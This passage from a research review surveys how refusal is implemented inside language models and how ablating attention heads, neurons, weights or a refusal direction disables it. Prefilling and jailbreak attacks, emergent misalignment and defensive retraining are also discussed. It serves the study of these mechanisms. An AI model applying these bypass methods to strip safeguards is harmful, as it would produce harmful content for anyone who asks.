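| Vicuna, shrunk | +0.11 | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

In Llama-2, flattening one attention head ended most refusals, while shrinking one had no measurable effect. The top ten heads under each treatment overlapped little, so these two results probably come from different heads.

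Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads detect signs of harm in a request, which a flattened head can no longer do. Some of the damage may instead come from spoofing, the problem that Li and Janson described, where the average that a flattened head writes misleads later layers.

The model lost little general ability, as measured by five ordinary tests. Flattening more than three heads lowered attack success again, because the model began to write nonsense, which the researchers, unlike Wei and colleagues, counted as a failed attack.

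### Why other studies found no such heads

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) zeroed the outputs of up to 20 top-ranked heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. This turned at most one refusal in each model into compliance.

The ablation method could explain much of this. Zeroing a head's output resembles the shrinking treatment, which also had almost no effect on Llama-2 when Sahara chose the heads. But when Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request, shrinking several of them raised attack success in Llama-2 by as much as 0.45.

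How the heads are chosen therefore matters too. Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by how much attention they paid to the system prompt, rather than by the effect of removing them. A head can attend to the safety instructions without refusals depending on it. Wei and colleagues had found that accurate probes were a similarly poor guide to which heads matter for refusals.

The prompts also differed. Zhou and colleagues used no system prompt and replaced each model's usual chat format with a bare question-and-answer layout, which may have made refusals easier to disrupt. Li and Kim's cuts to the same Llama-2 model did far more damage without a system prompt.

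Differences between the models may also matter, since even Vicuna, which shares a base model with Llama-2, responded much less to flattening. Scoring is a less likely explanation, because both studies searched for refusal phrases, and Zhou and colleagues' long list included words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which would tend to lower their count of successful attacks. A direct test would flatten and zero the same heads in the same models, with and without a system prompt.

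Refusals can also survive the loss of a whole attention layer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) removed the 40 attention layers of Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, one at a time. Only removing the first layer noticeably reduced refusals, from 16 of 16 to 11, and it also made replies less coherent.

Refusals could still depend on a larger group of heads working with other parts. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They attached an on-off switch to every candidate part and trained all the switches together, with a penalty for each one left on, rather than ranking parts one at a time. They report a set containing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. In a model with 1,024 heads,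 3.03% is about 30 heads, far more than the single head removed in Llama-2, and the set also includes neurons that a search of heads alone would miss.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also points to both attention heads and MLP layers. In three models, most heads contributed little to the activation directions associated with refusing, but a small subset contributed more. Late MLP layers also contributed.

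### Neurons that can restore safety

Most studies in this area remove parts from a model that refuses. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead tried to make an unsafe model safer by copying in neuron activations from a safer one.

They started from the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They trained each to follow instructions, saved a copy, and then trained it further to prefer harmless answers. They scored each MLP neuron by how much its activation differed between the two copies across whole replies. They then ran both copies side by side. At each token, they replaced the activations of the top-scoring neurons in the less safe copy with those from the safer copy, then let the less safe copy choose the next token.

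Borrowing about 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the total) was enough to recover most of the effect of safety training. Chen and colleagues reported a recovery of over 90%, measured by a separate model that scores how harmful each reply is. Their scores work out to a recovery of 81% to 102% on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, and 71% to 82% on HarmBench if only the improvement over the less safe copy is counted. Borrowing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each layer had no effect. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, over 95% of the selected neurons were the same.

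This is evidence of sufficiency, but it has two limits. First, the safety training could only rescale activations inside the MLP layers, so any change had to start there, and the experiment could not have shown that safety training works mainly through attention heads. Second, the copied activations come from a model that has already processed the request, so they may carry the result of an assessment computed elsewhere in that model.

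The neurons weren't dedicated to safety either. When the researchers trained another copy of the model to be helpful, about 15,000 of the neurons most affected were the same as in safety training. Copying the helpful model's activations on these neurons into the safety-trained model made it more helpful and less safe in all three model families, and the reverse swap had the opposite effect. The two kinds of training seem to set many of the same neurons to different levels, so zeroing those neurons would probably disturb both behaviours.

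Studies differ on how concentrated the effects of training are. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues examined DPO, a common form of preference training, in four models. Neurons that promote toxic text accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, and the rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Toxicity is narrower than refusal, but the result suggests that the neurons with an obvious role may explain only a small part of what training did.

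Studies also disagree about which type of layer is involved. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* reports that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters, lie mostly in attention layers and differ between languages. Researchers define "neuron" in different ways, so some of these findings are about different components.

### Searching again after the first neurons are gone

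Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, 2026) studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had 2 to 32 billion weights. The researchers defined a neuron as a single channel in any of several parts of the MLP or in the output of an attention layer. Most of the safety neurons they found were in the MLP gates of the middle layers. These gates control how strongly each hidden unit responds.

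To find safety neurons, they first trained probes to distinguish harmful requests the model had refused from harmless ones it had answered, and used them to narrow about a million candidates to around 2,000. They then replaced each remaining candidate's activation with its average on harmless requests and measured, across 250 harmful requests, how far this lowered the probability that the model's first word would signal a refusal. They counted a candidate as a safety neuron only if the drop was clearly larger than for 300 control neurons.

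Then they held all the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the whole search, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they confirmed 76 neurons in the first round, 22 in the second and 7 in the third. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives refusal rates on directly harmful requests, averaged over eight image conditions, including one with no image.

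| Model | Neurons found in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Fall in refusals, held-out text requests | Refusal rate on direct requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76, 22, 7 | 21.0 points | 84.8% to 12.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34, 10, 4 | 33.0 points | 93.0% to 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67, 30, 3 | 9.0 points | 98.3% to 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50, 55, 25 | 9.0 points | 97.9% to 57.9% |
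| Gemma-4-31B | 64, 29, 30 | 17.5 points | 98.4% to 71.7% |

Each of the ten models had between 48 and 130 such neurons, and disabling them lowered refusals on the held-out requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. Refusals on direct requests often fell further, partly because the researchers had selected requests that models reliably refuse, which left more room for a drop. General ability changed little. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most 7.4%.

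Disabling 48 neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B took the model from refusing almost everything to refusing almost nothing. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, the refusal rate stayed above 90% after 100 neurons were disabled. Finding important neurons therefore does not guarantee that most refusals depend on them.

Li and colleagues interpret the neurons found later as backups that take over when the first ones fail, an effect known as self-repair. That is plausible, but some of these neurons may have been active all along. The second stage tested only a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, so removing the confirmed neurons from the list could have let in others that had ranked just below the cutoff. Repeating the search without disabling the first set would help separate the two explanations.

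The same search with harmful images and a neutral question found no more than nine neurons in any model. Disabling these neurons had no consistent effect on new images. These models may have no small set of neurons for refusing harmful images, even where they have one for refusing harmful text.

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that, in seven models with up to 70 billion weights, refusals can depend on just one neuron.

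### The decision to refuse or only the wording?

A model can stop saying "I'm unable to assist" without starting to help. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a clear case of this in Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 MLP neurons.

For the first word of a reply, they subtracted the model's average score for complying words, such as "Sure", from its average score for refusing words, such as "Sorry". They compared each harmful request with an altered copy that the model recognized less readily as harmful. They ranked neurons by multiplying how much each one's activation changed between the two versions by how strongly its output pushed towards one set of words or the other. A neuron that reacts strongly but has no influence on the first word therefore scores close to zero.

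Removing the top 50 neurons, all in the last fifth of the network, shrank the gap between refusing and complying words by 57% on 200 HarmBench requests. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Setting the top 50 to the activations they had on harmful requests made the model refuse all six of the harmless requests tested.

Liu, Li and Wu work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose research group, Unit 42, publicized the finding that removing these neurons changed the format of 80% of replies to 520 harmful requests. The group's post describes refusal as a thin layer that an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable. The post omits the number of replies that complied. Three did (0.6%), and all three still included a disclaimer.

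In most cases (296 replies), the model went from refusing to warning. Asked for help with hacking, the intact model said it could not assist and that hacking was illegal. Without the 50 neurons, it skipped the opening apology and began with the warning. Another 96 replies were unclear, and some of those began an article or a story on the requested theme, so the count of three harmful replies may be too low. Some replies to requests about suicide became firmer refusals.

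A count based only on stock refusals could easily treat the 296 warnings, the 96 unclear replies and the three compliant ones as successful attacks, giving a success rate of 76%. The longer phrase list that Zhou and colleagues used would have counted many of the warnings as refusals. Liu and colleagues also report a smaller test in which removing the same 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. That test cut replies off after 60 tokens and probably counted warnings as compliance, since the larger test found so little compliance.

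These neurons seem to control how Qwen3-4B phrases a refusal much more than whether it helps. The finding does not hold consistently in other models. Removing the top 50 neurons reduced the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

The vision-language study found the same problem, to very different degrees across its ten models. Besides counting refusal phrases, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether each reply refused. They divided the change in judged refusals by the change in phrase counts and got ratios from 0.09 to 1.88. At a ratio of 0.09, a 50-point fall in refusal phrases would go with a fall of only 4.5 points in judged refusals, so the model has mostly lost its stock phrases. At ratios near or above 1, the lost phrases reflect a real loss of refusals. The figures in the table above come from the judge, so the collapse in Qwen3-VL-2B is more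 than a change of wording. However, the judge only sorted replies into refusing and complying, so its results do not show whether the compliant replies contain usable instructions.

### Training a model to refuse without its key neurons

Safety training may rely on parts of the model that formed during pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues replaced Llama-2-7b-chat's attention weights with those of its base model, it refused almost as reliably as before, although flattening a single head could end most refusals. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after chat training and found that the largest weight changes were all in attention layers, rather than in the 50 MLP neurons their method had picked out. A part can therefore be necessary for refusing even if safety training barely altered it.

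If training makes refusals depend on only a few neurons, changing the training might spread them across more. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a method called SafeNeuron, which identifies the neurons that a model's refusals rely on and freezes them during preference training. Any improvement then has to come from the rest of the network, which pushes the model to develop additional ways of refusing. Wei and colleagues had also frozen safety weights, but to protect the existing mechanism.

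Wang and colleagues report that the resulting models withstand the pruning of safety neurons much better and keep their general abilities. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) goes further by switching off the key neurons, along with some chosen at random, during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without them. It also reports greater resistance to attacks on neurons and no loss of general abilities.

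These results suggest that refusals depend on a small set of neurons because of how developers trained the model, not because refusing requires such a set. They also make the removal test harder to interpret, because the retraining deliberately adds redundancy. An attacker could search the retrained model again, so the most demanding test of the retraining is whether a new search, repeated over several rounds, finds another small set of neurons whose removal stops the model from refusing.

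## Is the ability to write harmful answers separate from refusal?

A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and jailbreaks, which get around refusals, depend on that. Orgad and colleagues therefore tried to remove the ability to write harmful answers without affecting refusal. In three models, they removed much of it by zeroing at most one weight in 100,000, and the models refused at least as often as before. The ability is separate from refusal in these models, but less completely than that result alone suggests, and much less so in models that had little safety training.

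### A score that keeps its sign

The method adapts SNIP, the score that Wei and colleagues used to find refusal weights, but keeps the sign instead of taking the absolute value:

score = w × gradient of the loss with respect to w.

The loss here is measured on a harmful answer, and zeroing w changes it by roughly minus the score. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of -0.6 scores -0.30, so zeroing it raises the loss by about 0.30 and makes the harmful answer less likely. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.6 scores +0.30, and zeroing it makes the harmful answer more likely. Ordinary SNIP gives both weights 0.30, although they have opposite effects on the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues removed only weights with negative scores.

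They needed harmful answers to compute the scores, but the intact models mostly refused to give them. They disabled refusals in a copy of each model and collected the copy's answers to 412 AdvBench requests. They also scored every weight on 412 everyday instructions from Alpaca, using absolute values because a weight that strongly affects ordinary work in either direction is worth protecting. They then took the set difference, as Wei and colleagues had.

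### How much harmfulness remained

A pruned model could look safer only because it refuses more, so the most informative test blocks refusals in two ways at once. Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind refusals and also prefilled the reply with the opening words of a compliant answer, which the model then continued.

Under this attack, the unpruned models scored 0.79 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), 0.64 (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) and 0.66 (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Pruning the harmful-answer weights cut these scores by 82%, 95% and 91%, and lowered scores on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, by no more than five percentage points.

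Those figures come from 100 AdvBench requests that the researchers also used to decide how many weights to remove. Pruning had a smaller effect on HEx-PHI, a separate collection from which they took 150 requests covering five kinds of harm. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The higher Qwen score came from the 32-billion-weight model, which could still write a fair amount of harmful text once it no longer refused.

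The researchers tried other attacks too, which leave the refusal weights in place. The table gives StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt, ten languages | 0.238 to 0.001 | 0.150 to 0.001 | 0.337 to 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance | 0.425 to 0.239 | 0.286 to 0.021 | 0.240 to 0.013 |
| Further training on harmless instructions | 0.300 to 0.036 | 0.204 to 0.083 | 0.224 to 0.153 |

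The near-zero scores in the first row can't show how much of the ability is gone, because pruning also makes these models refuse more. The invented examples are a partial exception to the good results, because with 16 of them in the prompt instead of 256, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the intact one (0.245 against 0.218).

When refusals are blocked, the pruned models often produce incoherent text instead of a safe answer. Qwen2.5-14B repeated a single letter in reply to one request, and Llama kept repeating half-formed warnings. Their replies to trivia questions stayed coherent. Instruction following declined the most, while Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% and its average on six reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. Qwen2.5-14B had similar losses.

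### Is it these weights in particular?

Zeroing random weights, matched in number and size, changed almost nothing, which rules out the number of weights as the cause. But this is a weak control, since most individual weights in a model this large don't matter much.

A stricter control kept the chosen weights and removed the next ones in the ranking. Harmfulness fell again, but by less than when the chosen weights were removed. The difference was largest in the Qwen models and under the strongest attack. In Llama, removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness nearly as much and damaged instruction following more. The ranking is clearly informative, but the weights' contribution to the ability to write harmful answers declines gradually down the list.

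To check whether the method would isolate any ability it was applied to, the researchers also tried it on factual recall, using answers to 1,000 trivia questions. Factual accuracy and harmfulness fell together, roughly in proportion, in all three models, so the method doesn't neatly separate every ability. However, factual recall is an awkward comparison because harmful answers usually need facts and StrongREJECT rewards specific information. A model that has lost its facts should score lower anyway. A narrow skill that nobody trained the model to withhold would make a better test.

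The same weights also contribute to more than one kind of harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues scored weights on one type of request, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They excluded requests that belonged to both types. Pruning on one type substantially reduced harmful answers of every other type they tested. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped more with each other than with the set for trivia, with which they had almost no weights in common.

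The role of the shared weights is less clear. They may support producing harmful content as such, or they may support complying with the kind of request the model has learned to refuse, as all the calibration answers did. The pruned Llama's new reluctance to give harmless financial advice fits the second reading at least as well as the first, because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading.

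### The double dissociation

Removing the weights for either harmful answers or refusals leaves the other behaviour in place. The scores below are for AdvBench requests. To measure harmfulness in the intact models and those without harmful-answer weights, the researchers prefilled the reply, since these models would otherwise refuse. They measured refusals without prefilling.

| Model and weights removed | Harmfulness | Requests refused |
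|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 0.55 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful-answer weights | 0.04 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal weights | 0.73 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 0.17 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmful-answer weights | 0.00 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusal weights | 0.78 | 4% |

This passes the comparisons that Davies requires. But refusing and complying are alternatives, unlike HM's long-term memory and KF's digit span, so a model that refuses to write harmful answers scores zero for harmfulness even if it can still write them. This is a problem for the Qwen rows, where even the intact model scored only 0.17 because it usually went back to refusing or warning after the prefilled opening. The test with refusals blocked is better evidence for Qwen, and it still shows the separation.

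Orgad and colleagues removed refusals using both the method of Wei and colleagues and a new one, which removes the weights at the opposite end of the signed ranking, where weights suppress harmful answers. The two methods had similar effects on behaviour, but the older one removed about 2,600 times as many weights. The earlier estimate of up to 3% for refusal therefore depends heavily on how the weights were chosen. The study also reports that the two sets of weights overlap by only 0.02% in Llama. If that figure is a Jaccard index, it is weak evidence that the sets are distinct, because sets of such different sizes could not overlap by more than about 0.04%.

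### Recognizing and explaining harm

A model that can't write malware may still be able to recognise that malware is harmful and explain why. To test this, Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned models whether a request was harmful, yes or no, and separately asked them to explain the harm. A second model graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

At first the pruned models mostly refused both the yes-or-no questions and the requests for an explanation. Qwen2.5-14B declined 91% of the former and 99% of the latter, up from 0% and 1%. The researchers avoided these refusals by prefilling the start of each answer, using a neutral opening for the yes-or-no questions and the beginning of an expected explanation for the others.

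| With a prefilled reply | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-14B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99%, 100% | 99%, 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98%, 68% | 100%, 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6, 4.2 | 5.0, 3.9 |

Orgad and colleagues describe these abilities as largely intact, which is true compared with the near-total loss of harmful answers. But the pruned Llama labelled almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, which would be a serious fault in a model used to moderate content.

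The separation is less clean in the other direction, because removing refusal weights damaged the ability both to recognise harm and to explain it. With the older method, for example, Qwen2.5-14B explained that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. Removing the weights that scored high for explaining harm made Llama incoherent across harmful topics, although it could still answer trivia questions. In Qwen, the same kind of removal made harmful answers more common after a prefilled opening, raising the score from 0.17 to 0.51.

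Pruning could not remove Llama's ability to recognise harm without severely damaging the model. It apparently could in Qwen, but the pruned model then answered "no" to virtually every question, harmful or not, and its average on the reasoning tests fell from 66% to 51%. Pruning may have removed Qwen's tendency to answer "yes" more than its ability to recognise harm. Of these pairs, only harmful answers and refusals show a convincing double dissociation.

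### One is concentrated in depth, the other is not

Pruning a narrow band of layers around or somewhat above the middle of each model is enough to end refusals, but no similarly narrow band is enough to end harmful answers. In Llama, pruning the most effective 16 consecutive layers lowered the score for harmful answers to 0.32, about as low as pruning across all layers did. Pruning the most effective band of eight left it at 0.61, close to the unpruned model's 0.67. In Qwen2.5-14B, pruning even the most effective half of the layers left a score of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for pruning across all of them. Orgad and colleagues take this to mean that refusal works like a gate at one point in the network, controlling access to an ability that depends on many layers.

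Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, place harmful generation mainly in the MLP blocks of late layers. They gave six small models pairs of prompts that differed by a few words, one harmful and one harmless, and copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one. Copying late MLP outputs brought the next-token probabilities closest to those of the harmless run. This is weak evidence that harmful generation is concentrated in those blocks, because we can't tell from the probabilities of a single token whether the model was about to comply or refuse, and late layers affect the next token most directly whatever the subject.

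### When the separation appears

Orgad and colleagues also used the copies of OLMo-3-7B from successive training stages to look for when harmful answers become separable. They pruned each copy by different amounts and recorded the largest drop in harmfulness they could get while losing at most five points on TriviaQA.

| Copy of OLMo-3-7B | Fall with prefilling | Fall with prefilling and refusal weights removed |
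|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 37.1% | not tested |
| Middle stage | 46.4% | not tested |
| Trained on long texts | 70.4% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Final model, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Pruning seemed to work well on the copy fine-tuned on examples, but the share of its replies with refusing or cautionary language had risen from 46% to 96%, and most of the benefit disappeared once the researchers blocked refusals. After preference training, most of the benefit remained even with refusals blocked. If a loss of ten points is acceptable, the last two copies reach 94.1% and 95.6%, while the fine-tuned copy stays at 38.5%.

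Preference training is the obvious candidate for the cause, but the evidence comes from one series of model copies from one developer, and each stage changes both the amount and the kind of training. Orgad and colleagues say that only a more controlled study could identify the cause.

Results for other models are broadly similar. With prefilling alone, pruning cut harmfulness by 47.5% in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and by 92.2% in its chat version. With refusals blocked, it cut harmfulness by only 12.2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. The pretrained Qwen2.5-14B is an exception, with a reduction of 93.5%, close to the chat version's 96.3%. It already refused or gave warnings in 48% of its replies, so its pretraining text probably included examples of refusals. Separability also seems to depend on model size. Among the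 Qwen2.5 chat models, the ability to write harmful answers was inseparable from general ability at 1.5 billion weights, separable with a significant loss of general ability at 7 billion, and easiest to separate at 14 and 32 billion.

### Emergent misalignment

If the same small set of weights produces many kinds of harmful answers, training a model to give one kind might make it more likely to give the others. That would explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others.

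To test this, Orgad and colleagues used three collections of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and investing. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one collection, had it answer 1,000 further prompts, and used the signed score to find the weights that supported those answers. They removed these weights from the original model and fine-tuned it again. Then they asked it open-ended questions and counted the coherent replies that were malicious or otherwise misaligned and were unrelated to the subject of the training.

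Such replies became much rarer after pruning. When trained on bad medical advice, the unpruned Qwen2.5-14B told a user who was fed up with her husband to steal from him for leverage, while the pruned one suggested couples therapy. Pruning weights found with one collection usually worked for the other two as well. The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the trained subject just as well as the unpruned ones, so pruning limited how far the behaviour spread without stopping the learning. Matched random pruning had no such effect. Pruning occasionally had side effects, notably a large drop in Qwen2.5-14B's coding ability after pruning on extreme sports.

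The weights behind bad advice are different from those behind answers to harmful requests, and removing the latter helped only occasionally. An earlier abstract of the study, which ICML lists as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, states that the compression of harmful abilities into few weights "explains emergent misalignment". The experiments support the narrower claim that different kinds of bad advice share one set of weights and answers to different kinds of harmful request share another.

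### What comes back with training

The pruned models partly recovered the ability to write harmful answers after fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples, so pruning had not erased the knowledge behind those answers.

The recovered answers were often poor. Asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama gave a detailed specification, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these 0.95 and 0.81, which hides most of the difference. Asked for a poem praising genocide, the unpruned model complied and the pruned one wrote a condemnation, but StrongREJECT scored the condemnation higher. Orgad and colleagues therefore had another model rate how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, from 1 to 10. The median for the unpruned models was 9. Pruning lowered the ratings in all three models, but some answers were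 still useful. We also can't infer much from 30 examples about the most a determined attacker could restore.

A model that keeps only the harmful-answer weights collapses, so the experiments show that these weights are necessary for harmful answers but not that they are a self-contained module.

### Pruning as a safety measure

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) also removes weights to reduce harmful answers, but its goal is to make the model safer rather than to find where the behaviour sits. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could learn the task alone. Si and colleagues suggest that models inherit "unsafe tickets" from pretraining. This claim is stronger than removing weights can support, since they did not test whether such a subnetwork can produce harmful answers by itself.

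Their method divides each weight's Wanda score on unsafe replies by its Wanda score on safe ones. A weight that is equally active in both gets a ratio near 1, however active it is. The method then prunes one weight matrix at a time, recalculating the scores as it goes, until it has removed about 3% of the model.

Pruning Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 cut the share of unsafe replies from 22.8% to 1.17%. Over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the quality of ordinary replies dropped from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Removing 3% evenly in a single pass was far worse, leaving 11.2% of replies unsafe and lowering quality to 2.70. Four kinds of jailbreak also succeeded less often against the pruned model. The one that worked best on the intact model, rewriting a request until it succeeds, fell from a 54.0% success rate to 21.8%.

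The three percent that Si and colleagues removed is thousands of times more than Orgad and colleagues removed, and it isn't clear that the two groups removed the same thing. After Si and colleagues pruned their model, its refusals of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. It also gave a lower probability to the first word of an unsafe reply and a higher one to stock refusals. Si and colleagues never blocked refusals to see what remained. When Orgad and colleagues blocked them in a later version of the same Mistral model, most of the apparent improvement disappeared.

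But more frequent refusal can't fully explain the drop in unsafe replies in every model. In a version of Llama-3-8B whose safeguards had been weakened by further training, the same method cut unsafe replies from 20.2% to 3.67%, while over-refusal also fell, from 43.0% to 24.3%. Either the model got better at distinguishing which requests to refuse, or it lost some of its ability to answer harmful ones, and only a test with refusals blocked could show which explanation is right.

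## Is refusal a single direction in a model's activations?

In 13 open chat models, removing one direction from the residual stream ended most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Later work found other directions with the same effect, and distinguished the direction for refusing from one for recognising harm. So one direction can be enough to control refusal, but other directions can control it too. Finding such a direction also gives little information about where refusal sits in the weights, because many components can contribute to the same direction.

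### Reading and steering

Representation engineering means finding patterns in a model's activations that correspond to a concept, such as honesty or harm, and changing the model's behaviour by altering those patterns. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call the two steps reading and control. To read a concept, they give the model texts that express the concept to different degrees, record the activations and fit a linear model to them to get a direction. To control behaviour, they strengthen or weaken the activations along that direction while the model runs.

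They compare this approach with a view in neuroscience that explains thought through the activity of whole populations of neurons rather than connections between individual ones. They doubt that circuits could ever fully explain a network, partly because some networks keep working after losing entire layers. But a network with redundant circuits could also keep working without those layers.

Reading is much weaker evidence than control, as Wei and colleagues' probes of attention heads showed.

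### Finding the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied both steps to refusal in chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They averaged the residual-stream vectors for a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaling this difference in means to length 1 gives a candidate direction r.

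The vectors vary across layers and tokens, so the researchers computed a candidate for each layer and each token position after the user's request. They then chose one candidate per model based on its effects. Removing it had to reduce refusals of harmful requests while leaving the model's output on harmless requests nearly unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusals of harmless requests.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and that harmful requests average (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (4, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives r = (1, 0). Directional ablation removes the component along r, turning (3, 4) into (0, 4). To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, the researchers instead added the unscaled difference, (4, 0). This moves a harmless request at (1, 4) to (5, 4), which is as far along r as the average harmful request.

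In this example, ablation sets the vector's component along r to 0, although harmless requests average 1. Like zero ablation, directional ablation can therefore cause spoofing.

Ablation made the models answer most harmful requests, but the effect could depend on the system prompt. In Llama-2-7B-chat, attack success on HarmBench was 79.9% without a system prompt and 22.6% with one. In Qwen-7B, it was 74.8% without one and 79.2% with one. Perhaps Llama-2 could still refuse by following the safety instructions in its system prompt after the direction was removed.

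### One direction, many places

Researchers apply directional ablation at every layer and token, so no component can reintroduce activity along the direction r. To get the same result by editing weights, they would have to change every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

Suppose 40 heads and MLP blocks each add 0.1 along r, for a total of 4. Zeroing one of them leaves 3.9, and zeroing 20 leaves 2, which may still be enough for the model to refuse. If one head instead added 3.5 of the 4, zeroing that head alone might end refusals. Directional ablation leaves 0 in both cases, so its success doesn't distinguish between them. The first case could explain why Srivastava and Panda saw almost no change after zeroing up to 20 heads in models that other methods can stop from refusing.

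Components in any layer can also read from the direction. Each head and MLP multiplies the residual stream by its own weights, and any weights that partly align with r will respond to it. Refusal can therefore occupy one dimension out of 4,096 and still depend on weights in every layer. A 2026 study of 24 open models found that refusal was spread widely across layers, especially in mixture-of-experts models with around a trillion weights.

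### More than one direction works

Arditi and colleagues chose the best of many candidate directions, so their result shows that one direction is enough but leaves open whether others exist. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, instead of averaging activations. They optimised the vector so that adding it caused refusals, and removing it caused harmful answers while changing the answers to harmless requests as little as possible.

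Across seven models, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, while removing the trained direction lowered them by 3.1. Some of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from an imprecise choice of direction. The remaining loss could mean that refusal and truthfulness are partly linked, or that the trained directions are still imprecise.

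Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They trained several directions b₁, b₂ and so on, all at right angles to one another, and took every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + ...

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. These combinations form a cone. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which includes (0.6, 0.8) but excludes (0.6, -0.8). The researchers ruled out negative values because subtracting a direction that promotes refusal would work against the others.

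"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model tested. To check that removing directions in a cone ended refusals, 256 were sampled from each. The least effective samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. The number of dimensions a cone can have may depend on the width of the model's residual stream, which is 1,536 numbers in the smallest Qwen2.5 model compared and 5,120 in the largest.

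In a cone, removing any single direction is enough to stop many refusals. This suggests that the directions are not backups for one another, because if b₁ could take over when b₂ was missing, removing b₂ alone would leave refusals intact.

One possible explanation is that the directions depend on each other. Removing one direction doesn't change another at right angles to it in the same layer, but the next layer computes from what is left, so the removal can weaken the other direction later. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and found that removing either one reduced how strongly later layers expressed the other.

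The researchers therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions are independent if removing either one from the activations doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other direction in any layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The researchers trained for this property by penalising any change in cosine similarity on harmful requests, measured at the last token.

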